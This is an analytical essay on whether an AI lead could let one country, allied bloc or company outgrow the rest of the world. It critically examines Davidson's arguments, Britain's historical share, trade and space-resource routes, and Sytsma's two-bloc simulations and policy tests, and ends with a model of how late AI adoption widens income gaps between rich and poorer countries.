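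Larger economies have not always grown faster. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* that in 1820 China produced 33% of world output, India 16%, Britain 5% and the United States 2%. Between 1820 and 1913, China's output rose by about 6% in total, while British output rose sixfold and American output 41-fold. If size alone had set growth rates, China would have grown six times as fast as Britain. By 1913 the combined share of China and India had fallen from 49% of world output to 16%.

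China in 1820 had no machines that could do the work of its people or scholars, so it could not turn a large output into faster research. Davidson's argument is about countries that can, so the nineteenth century doesn't refute it. However, China's case suggests that size helps only countries that already have the new technology. A large country that adopted AI late could lose share to a smaller one that adopted it early.

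### Trade and the one-half threshold

In the example of 60 and 40, each economy grows in isolation. Real countries sell each other machines and learn from each other's products, so a group of countries that trade freely grows more like a single large economy. Davidson accepts that this changes the argument, because the larger trading bloc now grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output, much less than the rest of the world combined.

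With the same equation and k = 0.001, if a country with an output of 25 stops trading with a bloc with an output of 75, its share falls to 10% after ten years and to about 1% after 13. Its threat to stop trading would therefore not be credible. Davidson also doubts that the country could bargain for a larger share, because the others would lose little if talks broke down. The natural deal splits the gains from trade so that everyone's share stays the same. He points out that the United States has traded with the world for a century without gaining a majority of world output this way.

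A country that produces more than half of world output has the stronger bargaining position. With 60%, for example, it can refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest of the world, so it can insist on terms that preserve its growth lead. This is why Davidson puts the threshold at one half.

The threshold assumes that the other countries act as one bloc. If they split into several groups that hardly traded with each other, a country with 30% of world output might be the largest unit in the world and could outgrow each of them. The two largest economies outside the United States are the European Union and China, and the equation cannot be used to predict whether they would join forces against an American lead, because that depends on politics.

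No country now produces half of world output, but Davidson says that the United States and its allies together do. He counts about 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. Adding South Korea and Taiwan would widen this narrow majority.

The bloc's majority of world output also depends on using market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity (PPP), the United States and the euro area together produce only 26% of world output, and the remaining allies are too small to bring the bloc to one half. PPP is arguably the better measure, because the premise is about how much an economy can build and how much research it can do. By that measure, a bloc of rich democracies would need a considerably larger share of world output before it could safely cut off other countries.

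### What Britain's rise implies for the United States

Davidson finds it quite plausible that a lead in AI would by itself lift the United States above half of world output. He cites Britain as a precedent, saying its share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. He writes that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

The calculation multiplies the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's by eight. It can't multiply the country's share of world output, because eight times the American share of 25% is 200%. The American ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 8/11, or 73%. China's share is about 20%, so its ratio would rise from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it a share of 67%.

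Odds are the right measure because a growth lead multiplies a country's odds, not its share of world output. Britain's initial share was so small that the choice between odds and shares hardly affected its figures. A share of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99, or about 1.01%.

The start date makes a much larger difference. The table uses Maddison's estimates and ends in 1870, when Britain's share peaked in his series at 9.1%. The last two columns apply Britain's gain to the American share, first at market exchange rates and then at PPP.

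| Start year | Britain's share at the start | Multiple of Britain's odds by 1870 | United States, starting from 25% | United States, starting from 14.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.7 | 74% | 60% |
| 1600 | 1.8% | 5.4 | 64% | 48% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.4 | 53% | 37% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8 | 38% | 24% |

Ending in 1913 instead would lower the figures in the fourth column by about two percentage points each.

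Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to around 1760, between the last two rows of the table. If Britain's gain is counted from that date, the same gain would take the United States to between 38% and 53%, at best barely over the threshold. Britain's odds had already risen 2.6-fold between 1500 and 1700, so the eightfold figure includes two centuries of growth from before the Industrial Revolution.

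The PPP column is the closer comparison because Maddison also corrected for price differences between countries. In that column, the United States' share passes one half only with the start date of 1500.

The early figures are also weak. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, says that Maddison's data for the years before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation". The Maddison Project, which continues his work, has since improved the estimates for many countries. But its regional estimates go back only to 1820, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2025), so a world share for 1500 still has to come from Maddison's older figures. The project's newer data are also evidence against an early start date. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that there were pockets of growth before 1820, but that the world economy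 began to accelerate only afterwards.

Britain never came close to producing half of world output, and its share fell to 8.3% by 1913 and 3.3% by 1998 as other countries industrialised. AI could spread differently from steam power, and a country that starts with a quarter of world output needs a much smaller gain to reach half than Britain did. It has to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's, which takes 11 years with a growth lead of 10 percentage points and under four years with a lead of 30. The claim that the United States could pass one half may therefore still be right, but it depends on how large a growth lead AI would give the country, and Britain's history provides little evidence about that.

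### The cost of cutting trade

Even a country with most of the world's output could not make everything it needs. Semiconductors are the clearest case, because making them takes many steps spread across many countries. The Dutch company ASML, for example, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could build more of those machines.

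Davidson agrees that a sudden break in trade would be expensive, and imagines that output everywhere might fall to a third of its previous level. But if the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards and could still outgrow the rest. Because both sides would know this, the United States might get a deal that spared everyone the loss and preserved its growth lead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output kept growing, but more slowly for a while. Davidson finds this gradual version especially plausible.

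He adds that the loss might not last long. If output doubled every year both before and after the break, it would take about 19 months to recover from a threefold fall. If output doubled every week, it would take 11 days. At today's growth of 3% it would take 37 years, so the reply works only once growth is already extremely fast.

Recovery is slower under Davidson's own equation, which makes the growth rate proportional to output. Cutting output to a third therefore also cuts the growth rate to a third, and an economy that had been doubling every year would need almost three years to recover. Rivals would also slow down, but during those years the leader would be poorer than if it had kept trading, and its government would have to defend the choice to stop trading to its voters.

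The reply also depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell threefold and everyone else's only twofold, a 60 to 40 lead would become a 20 to 20 tie. It is hard to know who would lose more, because the leader would have better AI but the other countries would have more of the specialised suppliers. A country that planned to cut trade would therefore want to build its own replacements for the critical suppliers first, which would take time and alert other countries to its plans.

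### A bloc that could split again

If a group that controls most of the world's output can outgrow everyone else, a majority within that group can then outgrow the rest of the group. Davidson illustrates this with 100 people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25. If this continues, the winning group shrinks to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc, since most of its members would eventually be outgrown too.

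Davidson gives four reasons why the fear might not stop a bloc from forming. Its members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might unite them, and a smaller group might have no similar cause to unite it against the rest later. They might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the leader might be a single country, whose government could prevent half of its economy from breaking away.

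He finds the replies about ideology and government the most convincing. The reply about government does not help a bloc of allies, though, and only a bloc has half of world output today. Davidson puts the bloc's share of world output at 50.5% and the United States' share at 25%. With one small partner, such as Australia, the United States would hold a majority of the bloc's output and could leave out Europe and Japan. The allies would therefore have more reason to worry than the United States, and they might ask for guarantees before agreeing to cut off other countries, such as their own AI data centres or a share in the leading AI companies. Such guarantees would spread the technology within the bloc and make it harder for any one member to pull away.

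### Taking resources in space

A country could also gain share by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but he thinks the sun's energy is by far the largest. Less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and if raw materials did not run short, output could grow about a billionfold.

A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. That would take nine centuries if output kept doubling every 30 years, as it has in recent history, or three decades if it doubled every year. Energy from space would therefore affect national shares within a lifetime only if growth had already become very fast, so this second route depends on much of the first.

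Whether the race for space would change countries' shares of world output depends on how the resources would be divided. A country with 60% of world output might be able to build 60% of the spacecraft and take 60% of the energy, leaving the shares unchanged. Other countries would have good reason to insist on at least their proportional part, since a country that took everything could later dominate them. But the first to arrive might be able to take nearly everything, or the leader might win the others' consent by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. Forethought leaves this question open.

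Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose that better technology has given one country 90% of world output. Eventually it reaches the limits of what technology can do, and the others catch up, as the smaller economy did in the example with a ceiling of 600. Once every country has the same technology, output depends on how much energy and material each one controls. If the leading country controls a quarter of the world's resources, its share of output would fall to about a quarter. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, it would keep about 90% of output even after the others caught up.

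This is probably the more important contribution of the space argument, because superexponential growth alone gives no reason to expect a lead to last. But the argument is in tension with Davidson's aim of finding a route to dominance that breaks no international norms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, and a country that took most of the sun's energy would at least come close to violating it.

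### Could a single company do it?

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would have one advantage over a country, which is that its managers can refuse any deal that helps competitors, while a government has to restrain many firms that each want to sell abroad.

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and then use its lead to buy up most of the world's chips, lobby for favourable rules or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would by then do far more mental work than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work. It would still need factories, machines and robots, almost all of which would belong to others.

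Davidson estimates the world's physical capital at $400 trillion, based on world output of about $100 trillion and four dollars of capital for every dollar of yearly output. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If its capital doubles every month, nine doublings give

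$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. The $400 trillion is also slightly out of date. With world output now at $128 trillion, the same ratio gives $512 trillion, which the company would only match. The example also assumes that everyone else's capital stays constant for nine months, and if it grew, the company would need still more.

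Davidson later decided that he had started his timeline too early. A rival that develops AGI while the company is far ahead in software still can't match it. The company keeps its lead in mental work until its software stops improving quickly and the rival reaches the same level. By then the company would have had much better AI for designing robots and more time to experiment with them, so a one-month doubling time is easier to imagine.

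Davidson said he would bet against even the scenario he came to find most plausible. It has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital at the start, and a doubling time that begins at about a month and keeps falling. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion in six months takes between 10 and 11 doublings, or one every 17 days on average.

A government would also have strong reasons to step in, because factories on this scale could make weapons as well as robots. Davidson's company would have to hold off regulators, courts and the security services for the whole period, and it could not hide its plan from them while building hundreds of trillions of dollars' worth of machinery.

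### A small country with a head start

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, thinks Davidson's conclusion is too cautious. In a reply to the essay, he argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it were far enough ahead in an intelligence explosion, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. He thought a lead of years would definitely be enough and a lead of months might be.

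Kokotajlo argues that if AI makes progress 100 times faster than usual, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of ordinary progress. In his example, Israel has a six-month lead over the United States. It could sell software, medicines and films to the whole world, spend the income on minerals and machines, and be building advanced robots in large numbers while the United States was still converting its first factories. By the time other countries had equally good AI, Israel would have more than half of the world's useful industry.

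He conceded that the example is unlikely because it assumes that the United States would need the full six months to catch up. The United States has far more computing power than Israel and would probably catch up fast. He also described the speeds in *AI 2027* as a very unconfident guess.

Israel would need extreme growth to produce half of world output. It produces roughly 0.5%, or 1/199 of what the rest of the world produces, so its output relative to the rest of the world's would have to double nearly eight times. That ratio would have to double about every three and a half weeks to reach half of world output within six months, or about every three months to reach it within two years.

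Davidson agreed that a country that gained more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the end of the intelligence explosion could outgrow the rest of the world. He was less confident that capital could double that quickly so soon after the explosion. If software progress levelled off and industry then took many years to build up, lagging countries would have equally good AI for most of that time and could catch up.

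He also doubted that the leader could keep the gains for itself. It would move fastest by working with existing companies such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but they could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could find a way around them, for example by hacking ASML, buying it or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its most valuable knowledge offline and in its engineers' heads, and that even with the suppliers' help, copying its factories would take many months and use up most of a six-month lead.

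Davidson also questioned why the gains would stay within one country's borders. An Israeli AI company would do business with some Israeli firms and many more foreign ones, and the foreign firms would grow too. Unless the company and the government acted as one, Israel would outgrow the rest of the world only if the company did so by itself.

They disagree mainly about how far software can improve before it levels off, how quickly robots can then build more robots, and how long the leader can stay the only one with superintelligent AI. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best point was that if the leader could hold its rivals back for years, for instance by sabotage, ASML would have no runner-up to wait for.

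## A two-bloc model of when an early lead becomes lasting dominance

In Davidson's model, the leading country outgrows others only if it can stop them from copying its technology. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asked whether a leader could pull away even while its technology kept spreading to a rival. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a single country or a bloc of allies.

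Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a regime in which economic feedback keeps widening an initial lead until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters more than its size. A leader with 30% more output per person can have a decisive economic advantage if feedback is steadily widening the gap, but a leader with five times the follower's output per person does not have one if the gap is closing. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the concept covers only economic resources, and a country could have a decisive economic advantage without wanting to dominate others.

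### Three gaps that feed one another

Each bloc makes a single good using machines, people and AI, which can do any work that people can. Output per person depends on technology (how much each unit of work produces), deployment (how much AI labour the bloc adds to its human labour) and machines. A bloc also needs hardware, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, to run its AI.

The model tracks the gaps between the blocs as logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, 1.61 five times as much and 4.61 a hundred times as much. With Δ (delta) for "leader minus follower", the equations are:

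change in Δx per year = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz per year = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

change in Δh per year = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

- Δx, Δz and Δh are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and Δy is the gap in output per person.
- φ (phi), ξ (xi) and ψ (psi) are the leader's head starts in technology, deployment and hardware. They last for a few months or years and then fade.
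- λx, λz and λh (lambda) are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself. A value of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years, as the follower copies and catches up. A positive λx means that better AI helps the leader to build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.
- β (beta) is how much the leader's technology improves from the experience of running AI on a large scale.
- ρ (rho) is how much better technology increases deployment.
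- μ (mu) is how much a gap in output adds to the hardware gap, because a richer bloc can build more data centres.
- τ (tau) is how strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment.

Hardware "binds" when the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap. The leader then lacks the hardware to run the extra deployment, so it learns only from the AI it can run.

The gap in output also depends on machines:

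Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz),

where κ (kappa) is machines per person and α (alpha), capital's share of income, is 0.3. When hardware binds, Δh takes the place of Δz.

Sytsma treats investment in two ways. With fast capital, investors immediately supply all the machines that higher productivity justifies, so a leader that is twice as productive as the follower has twice the output per person. With slow capital, the leader has to build up its machines out of savings. Its output per person starts at only about 1.6 times the follower's, and takes between 8 and 14 years to get halfway from there to double. Slow capital gives the follower time, but it doesn't stop a technology gap from widening.

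### Three routes to divergence

Once the head starts have faded, the gaps either shrink to nothing or grow without limit. They can grow in three ways.

The simplest is self-improving technology, where λx is above 0. The technology gap then widens on its own, and nothing else in the model can stop it, because learning from deployment only adds to it. With the other feedbacks switched off, the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's grows exponentially at rate λx, so the size of λx matters a lot. If the leader's technology starts 10% better, after 20 years it is twice as good as the follower's with λx at 0.1, and more than a million times as good with λx at 0.25.

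The second route needs no self-improvement. Sytsma calls it the development flywheel: wide deployment produces data and experience, which improve the technology, which makes further deployment worthwhile. Suppose that both λx and λz are negative and hardware is plentiful. For a given technology gap, the deployment gap settles where the boost from technology equals the rate of catch-up, so

Δz = ρ × Δx/(−λz).

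This deployment gap adds β times its size to the technology gap each year, while copying removes −λx × Δx. The technology gap therefore widens if β × ρ/(−λz) is larger than −λx, or

βρ > λx × λz.

Research sectors reinforce each other in much the same way in Davidson and colleagues' model.

The third route applies when hardware binds. The leader's higher output pays for more data centres, which let it run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its output again. With fast capital, Δy equals Δx + Δh, so the hardware equation becomes

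change in Δh per year = μ × Δx + (λh + μ) × Δh.

The same reasoning as before gives the condition

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

Sytsma calls this route a hardware moat, because a shortage that slows both blocs can end up protecting the richer one.

### The same lead with and without enough hardware

Sytsma's illustrative "stable gap" case shows how much the hardware limit matters. In this case, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

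If hardware is plentiful, the deployment gap settles at 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7 times the technology gap. Learning from that much deployment widens the technology gap by 53% a year, while copying closes only 15%. The flywheel condition is met because βρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225), so the leader pulls away. Deployment takes time to catch up with technology, so the log gaps grow more slowly than the 53% and 15% rates alone would give, doubling about every five years.

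If hardware is the limiting factor, the hardware gap settles at half the technology gap (0.05/0.10). Learning then adds 10% a year to the technology gap while copying removes 15%, so the follower catches up. Equivalently, βμ = 0.01 is less than λx × (λh + μ) = 0.015.

It catches up very slowly, though. The equations give a half-life of more than 30 years for the gap, so it looks stable on Sytsma's 20-year chart. The result is also close to the threshold. If β and μ were each 20% larger, the gap would slowly widen.

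In this example, only the shortage of hardware keeps the leader from pulling away. The deployment gap soon outgrows the hardware gap, because technology raises deployment eight times as strongly as income raises hardware. A leader that overcame its hardware limit, for example with much more efficient chips, could therefore turn a slowly closing gap into a widening one, even if its rival copied as fast as before.

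Divergence is also possible when all three gaps would close quickly on their own. In Sytsma's flywheel case, each λ is −0.2 and AI is no more productive than people, but β and ρ are both 0.9, so their product, βρ, is 0.81, well above the threshold of 0.04. Such strong feedback is purely an assumption, so the case shows that the second route is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Four thousand simulated races

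Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. Every value within a parameter's range was equally likely, and each draw was independent of the others.

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast past research loses value (lower end), and a calculation about automated AI research (upper end) |
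| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to about −0.10 | The time it takes to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ | 0.003 to 0.10 | Spending between today's level for cloud computing and a wartime effort of 10% of GDP |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | None |
| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| φ, ξ and ψ | 0 to 1 | None |

The 4,000 runs covered eight combinations of capital speed and length of head start. Sytsma counted a run as convergent if its parameters implied that the gaps would eventually close. He divided the rest by whether the leader's output per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

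| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges, but stays below a hundredfold gap | Reaches a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22% | 33% | 45% |
| 12 months | Fast | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
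| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

If the two blocs have equal populations, a hundredfold gap in output per person gives the leader 100/101 of their joint output, or 99%. If the follower had four times as many people, as China has compared with the United States, the leader's share would be 96%. With equal populations, a leader that spent 10% of its output on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's total annual output.

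These are shares of the two blocs' combined output, not of world output. The model has no third countries, so its results don't show how much of the world economy would belong to neither bloc.

In the fourth column's runs, the leader's output per person was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years, giving it 57% of joint output if the blocs are of equal size. A gap can therefore meet the model's mathematical test for divergence while national shares barely change for two decades.

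The length of the head start hardly changed how many runs converged, but it changed how many reached a hundredfold gap. The large head starts explain part of this. An average draw of 0.5, applied to both technology and deployment for 24 months, gives a leader with fast capital about seven times the other bloc's output per person before any feedback. After three months, the same draw puts it 28% ahead.

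Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. Another 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware, and two by the flywheel alone. The flywheel route is rare because it requires plentiful hardware, and once technology starts to drive deployment, deployment usually grows faster than hardware. Hardware then becomes the limiting factor, and further divergence depends on reinvestment.

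The routes also differ in speed. In a summary with the same title as the report, Sytsma writes that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took only three years.

### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent the outcome. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to when the leader was five times ahead, and changed some parameters from then on.

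He tested two packages of policies. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its data centres. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets through measures such as technical standards and government purchasing rules. At medium strength, it cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20% and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each package makes these changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times as large. The table gives the share of runs in which each package prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

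| Policy package | Strength | Runs with self-improving technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where medium denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed it by an average of 0.9 years with self-improvement and 4.9 years without.

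The policies do poorly against self-improvement largely because of how Sytsma defined them. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, but the simulations include positive values as high as 0.5, and only about 8% of the positive draws are below 0.04. So in most of these runs, the technology gap keeps feeding itself after the policy starts. A policy that lowered λx by 0.3 would presumably do much better, but Sytsma had no evidence on how far real policies could lower it. The results in the last column are also uncertain because they come from only about 80 runs.

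Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The results support this better for self-improving technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25% of runs if it started early, compared with 12% if it started at a fivefold gap. In runs without self-improving technology, strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points. At a fivefold gap, strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial, so force mattered too.

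The tests also leave out the follower's costs and any retaliation. A follower with a fifth of the leader's output per person could restrict the leader's access to chips only if it controlled something the leader's chipmakers needed. Even then, the restrictions may only delay the leader. Sytsma's later report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

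### Why the run shares are not probabilities

About half of the runs reach a hundredfold gap, but this share depends heavily on the range chosen for λx, so it can't be read directly as the probability that AI leads to extreme dominance. Sytsma draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws have a positive λx, which means that technology is self-improving. All of these runs must diverge, because nothing in the model can offset a positive λx. Most of the divergence therefore results from the chosen ranges.

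About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (between 5% and 6%). Someone who accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges but gave self-improvement only a 10% chance would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases, compared with 51% across all runs.

A positive λx is also a demanding condition, because AI progress has to be self-sustaining and the leader's gains have to outpace the follower's copying. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, AI progress was not yet self-sustaining.

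The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year and supposes that automated research would quadruple that rate. He then assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that half remains as a lead over the follower. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds down.

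But this figure is the total amount by which faster research would widen the technology gap each year, whereas λx is the yearly widening per unit of existing gap. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, which means the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the other bloc's. When the gap is larger, it widens faster in the model than the original calculation implies.

Sytsma acknowledges that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and gives this as his reason for using wide ranges. He argues that narrow ranges would suggest false precision and could exclude important cases. He also says that the results describe the structure of competition and are not forecasts. These are reasonable grounds for using the simulations to explore what could happen, but not for assuming that an outcome seen in half of the runs has a 50% chance of occurring.

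The report's robustness checks do not settle the matter either, because neither changes how often λx is positive. Lowering the threshold from hundredfold to fiftyfold raises the share of runs that reach it by about one percentage point. Lowering capital's share of income to 0.1 changes the results by less than a percentage point.

The published simulations also give every head start to the same bloc. Its head starts in technology, deployment and hardware range from 0 to 1, so no run has one bloc with better AI and the other with more factories and data centres using it. Sytsma's summary suggests that China might gain an advantage through large-scale deployment without the best models. The equations could represent such a contest.

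### Faster copying and limits to technology

However large the technology gap is, it shrinks by a constant percentage each year when λx is negative and grows by a constant percentage when λx is positive. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy and stronger reasons to copy it.

Sytsma considers this objection in a footnote. If catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, he writes, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would end at a very large but finite gap. The size of that gap would depend on how quickly catch-up strengthened, which he does not estimate. Suppose λx starts at 0.1 but falls by 0.1 for each increase of 1 in Δx. Without the other feedbacks, the technology gap would stop growing when Δx reached 1. With fast capital and equal populations, the leader would then have about 73% of joint output instead of 99%.

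Copying could also be much faster than any of the simulations allow. At Sytsma's lowest value for λx, −0.30, the technology gap halves in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing frontier AI, in which the follower closes about 11% of the capability gap every month by learning from the leader. At that rate, diffusion alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind, and diffusion accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

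Gan's rate comes from fitting the model to a scenario in which the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, not from measurement. It also describes AI capability, while Sytsma's x covers technology across the economy, which probably spreads more slowly. But the comparison shows how much the speed of copying matters. With λz at −0.15, the flywheel needs βρ above 0.0225 if λx is −0.15, but above 0.19 if λx matches Gan's rate.

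Another possibility is that technology has a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a theoretical argument comparing AI models whose training budgets grow exponentially with "meek" models whose budgets stay constant. Better chips and algorithms improve both kinds. On any measure of performance that has a maximum, the expensive models get close to it first, but the meek ones eventually follow and the gap shrinks. Sytsma's technology gap, by contrast, has no maximum. Economic value may keep rising after test scores level off, so the argument applies only if AI's usefulness also levels off.

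Matching the leader's AI models might not be enough for the follower to catch up. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Sytsma points out in his summary that such efficiency gains do not necessarily close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

In his own model, though, the leader's advantages in deployment and hardware would fade if copying kept the two blocs' technology equal, because in the simulations λz is always negative and λh is almost always more negative than μ is positive. With the values from the stable-gap case, a hardware gap would halve in about seven years. The infrastructure lead would matter in the long run only if it gave the leader better technology that the follower could not quickly copy.

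### When AI cannot replace everyone

The model also assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so a bloc can add AI workers without ever running short of people. Sytsma calls this an idealised limit and relaxes it in an appendix, where effective labour per person becomes

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here a is the amount of AI labour per person, η (eta) is its productivity compared with a person's, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and people.

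When AI does little of the work, adding more of it raises effective labour only slightly, which weakens every feedback that depends on deployment. This weakening fades as AI takes over most of the work. If σ is 2 and AI contributes as much labour as people do, 1% more AI raises effective labour by 0.5%. If AI contributes 100 times as much, the increase is 0.9%, close to the 1% that perfect substitution would give. Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution would change when a decisive economic advantage occurs but would not necessarily prevent one.

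This reply works if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, some human work remains essential, and the same formula caps effective labour however much AI a bloc adds. Two blocs that both used AI heavily would then be close to the same cap, and the gap in deployment would add almost nothing to the gap in output. The flywheel and the hardware moat would both have much less effect. Self-improving technology could still produce divergence, because in Sytsma's equations better technology also raises the output of people AI cannot replace.

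## The argument that late-adopting countries fall behind

Most countries will never build a leading AI model, but their firms can often use one over the internet soon after it comes out. Even with this access, a poor country could fall behind, because it may take years before AI and robots are worth using on its farms and in its factories.

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) uses a simple growth model to argue that countries that adopt AI late fall behind. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published the essay, and its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants there to speed up growth in poor countries. The essay starts from a historical precedent. In 1800, output per person was roughly five times as high in Britain as in Mali. The technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali, but so slowly that the ratio is now roughly 25.

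### How a fixed delay widens the income gap

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note to the essay, treats production as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest, so output is

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1−f),

where K is the stock of machines and L is the number of workers. The machines are divided among the automated tasks and the workers among the others, which is why f and 1 − f appear in the denominators.

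The exponent on K is f, so automation weakens the diminishing returns that normally slow growth. Doubling the number of machines raises output by 32% when f is 0.4, by 87% when f is 0.9 and by 100% when f is 1.

As machines get cheaper and better, f follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. In the central scenario, the leading economies (the rich countries and China) automate everything over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve D years later, where D is 10.

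Let b(t) be the extra growth that AI brings t years after the takeoff starts. By year t, a country that adopts AI immediately has had all of this extra growth, while a country with a lag of D years has had only what the first country had by year t − D. The gap between them is therefore the extra growth of the last D years:

ln(income without the lag / income with the lag) = b added up from year t − D to year t.

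Once b settles at its final level, B, the sum is B × D. Growth rises by 16 percentage points in the central scenario, so B × D is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, and e^1.6 is 4.95. Average income is therefore about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

The table shows the central scenario year by year. Both growth-rate columns are for the same group of poorer countries, which would grow at 2.5% a year without AI.

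| Year | Growth without the lag | Growth with a 10-year lag | Income without the lag, as a multiple of income with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 12.7% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18.5% | 4.9% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18.5% | 12.7% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18.5% | 18.5% | 5.0 |

The gap is hardly visible for the first five years and widens most between years 10 and 20. It stops widening in year 25, when the late adopters finish automating, so Latham-Proença ends his calculations there. The gap levels off because growth does, whereas in Davidson's example growth never stopped accelerating, so a constant lag produced a gap that grew without limit.

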